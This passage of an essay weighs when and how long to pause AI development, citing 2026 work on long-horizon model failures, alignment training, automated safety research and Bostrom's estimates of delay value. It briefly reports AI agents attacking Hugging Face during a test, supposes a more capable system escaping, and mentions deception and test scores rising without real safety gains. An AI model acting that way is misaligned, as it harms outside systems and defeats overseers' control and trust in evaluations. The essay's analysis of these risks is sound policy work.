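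Barnett could reply that people found these faults by using AI, as he predicted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) partly supports him. When employees used a model built for long tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. But OpenAI learned this from limited internal use, and suspended access to the model before designing new tests. This is evidence for trying systems cautiously and stopping when they fail, not for releasing them widely as soon as possible.

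### Progress in alignment research

Better barriers would matter less if developers could train AI to behave well in situations its training didn't cover. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that some training does improve behavior in new situations. After they trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the models' misbehavior fell to about zero in a test that put them in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories about AI behaving well. Training on cases like those in the test improved the models' scores on it, but not their results in separate audits.

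This is progress, but it also shows how a developer could improve test scores for a year without making AI safer. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly."

AI may speed up safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues used AI agents to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If the same approach works on frontier systems, a year of delay could soon allow much more safety research than a year does today.

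AI is much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of safety proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans and 50 percent for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third below it. Automated researchers can therefore make fast progress on failures people already know how to measure, but a superintelligence might fail in ways nobody has thought to test for.

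### How people use the time, and when they take it

Some benefits of delay require no safety research. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* predicts that with more time before AI automates its own development, governments and companies will get used to AI and become better at adopting it. But by then, AI-generated propaganda may also have begun to do harm, and the danger from biological weapons may have grown. A delay without safety research could therefore leave society better or worse prepared, and it wouldn't solve alignment.

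A pause can also produce little useful work. Bostrom warns of "safety theater," in which companies spend their effort complying with rules that don't reduce the real dangers. According to *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, even spreading useful safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish developers who value their own survival should take larger risks than would be best for humanity. A technique that made a reckless launch somewhat safer might persuade such a developer to go ahead.

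The timing of a pause could matter more than its length. Bostrom expects a small change in the length of a pause after AGI exists to matter more than a similar change in AGI's arrival date, because studying the real system would bring large safety gains. The table applies his assumed rates of progress to a risk that starts at 20 percent. If AI would prevent every death, the break-even figure is between 0.6 and 0.7 percentage points in each row.

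| Year of delay | Fall in extinction risk |
|---|---|
| A year before AGI exists | 1 point |
| First year after AGI arrives | 8.6 points |
| Second year after | 1.3 points |
| Eighth year after | 0.2 points |

On these assumptions, the first year of delay after AGI arrives is by far the most valuable, and the eighth is worthwhile only if AI would prevent less than about a quarter of deaths. The exact figures are not very reliable, but the events of 2026 fit the general pattern. OpenAI learned about its weaknesses by running highly capable agents, and a pause several years earlier could hardly have revealed them.

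The same events also show the danger of leaving a delay until late, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test rather than after a launch. If a much more capable system escaped in the same way, the year when safety research is most productive could also be the most dangerous.
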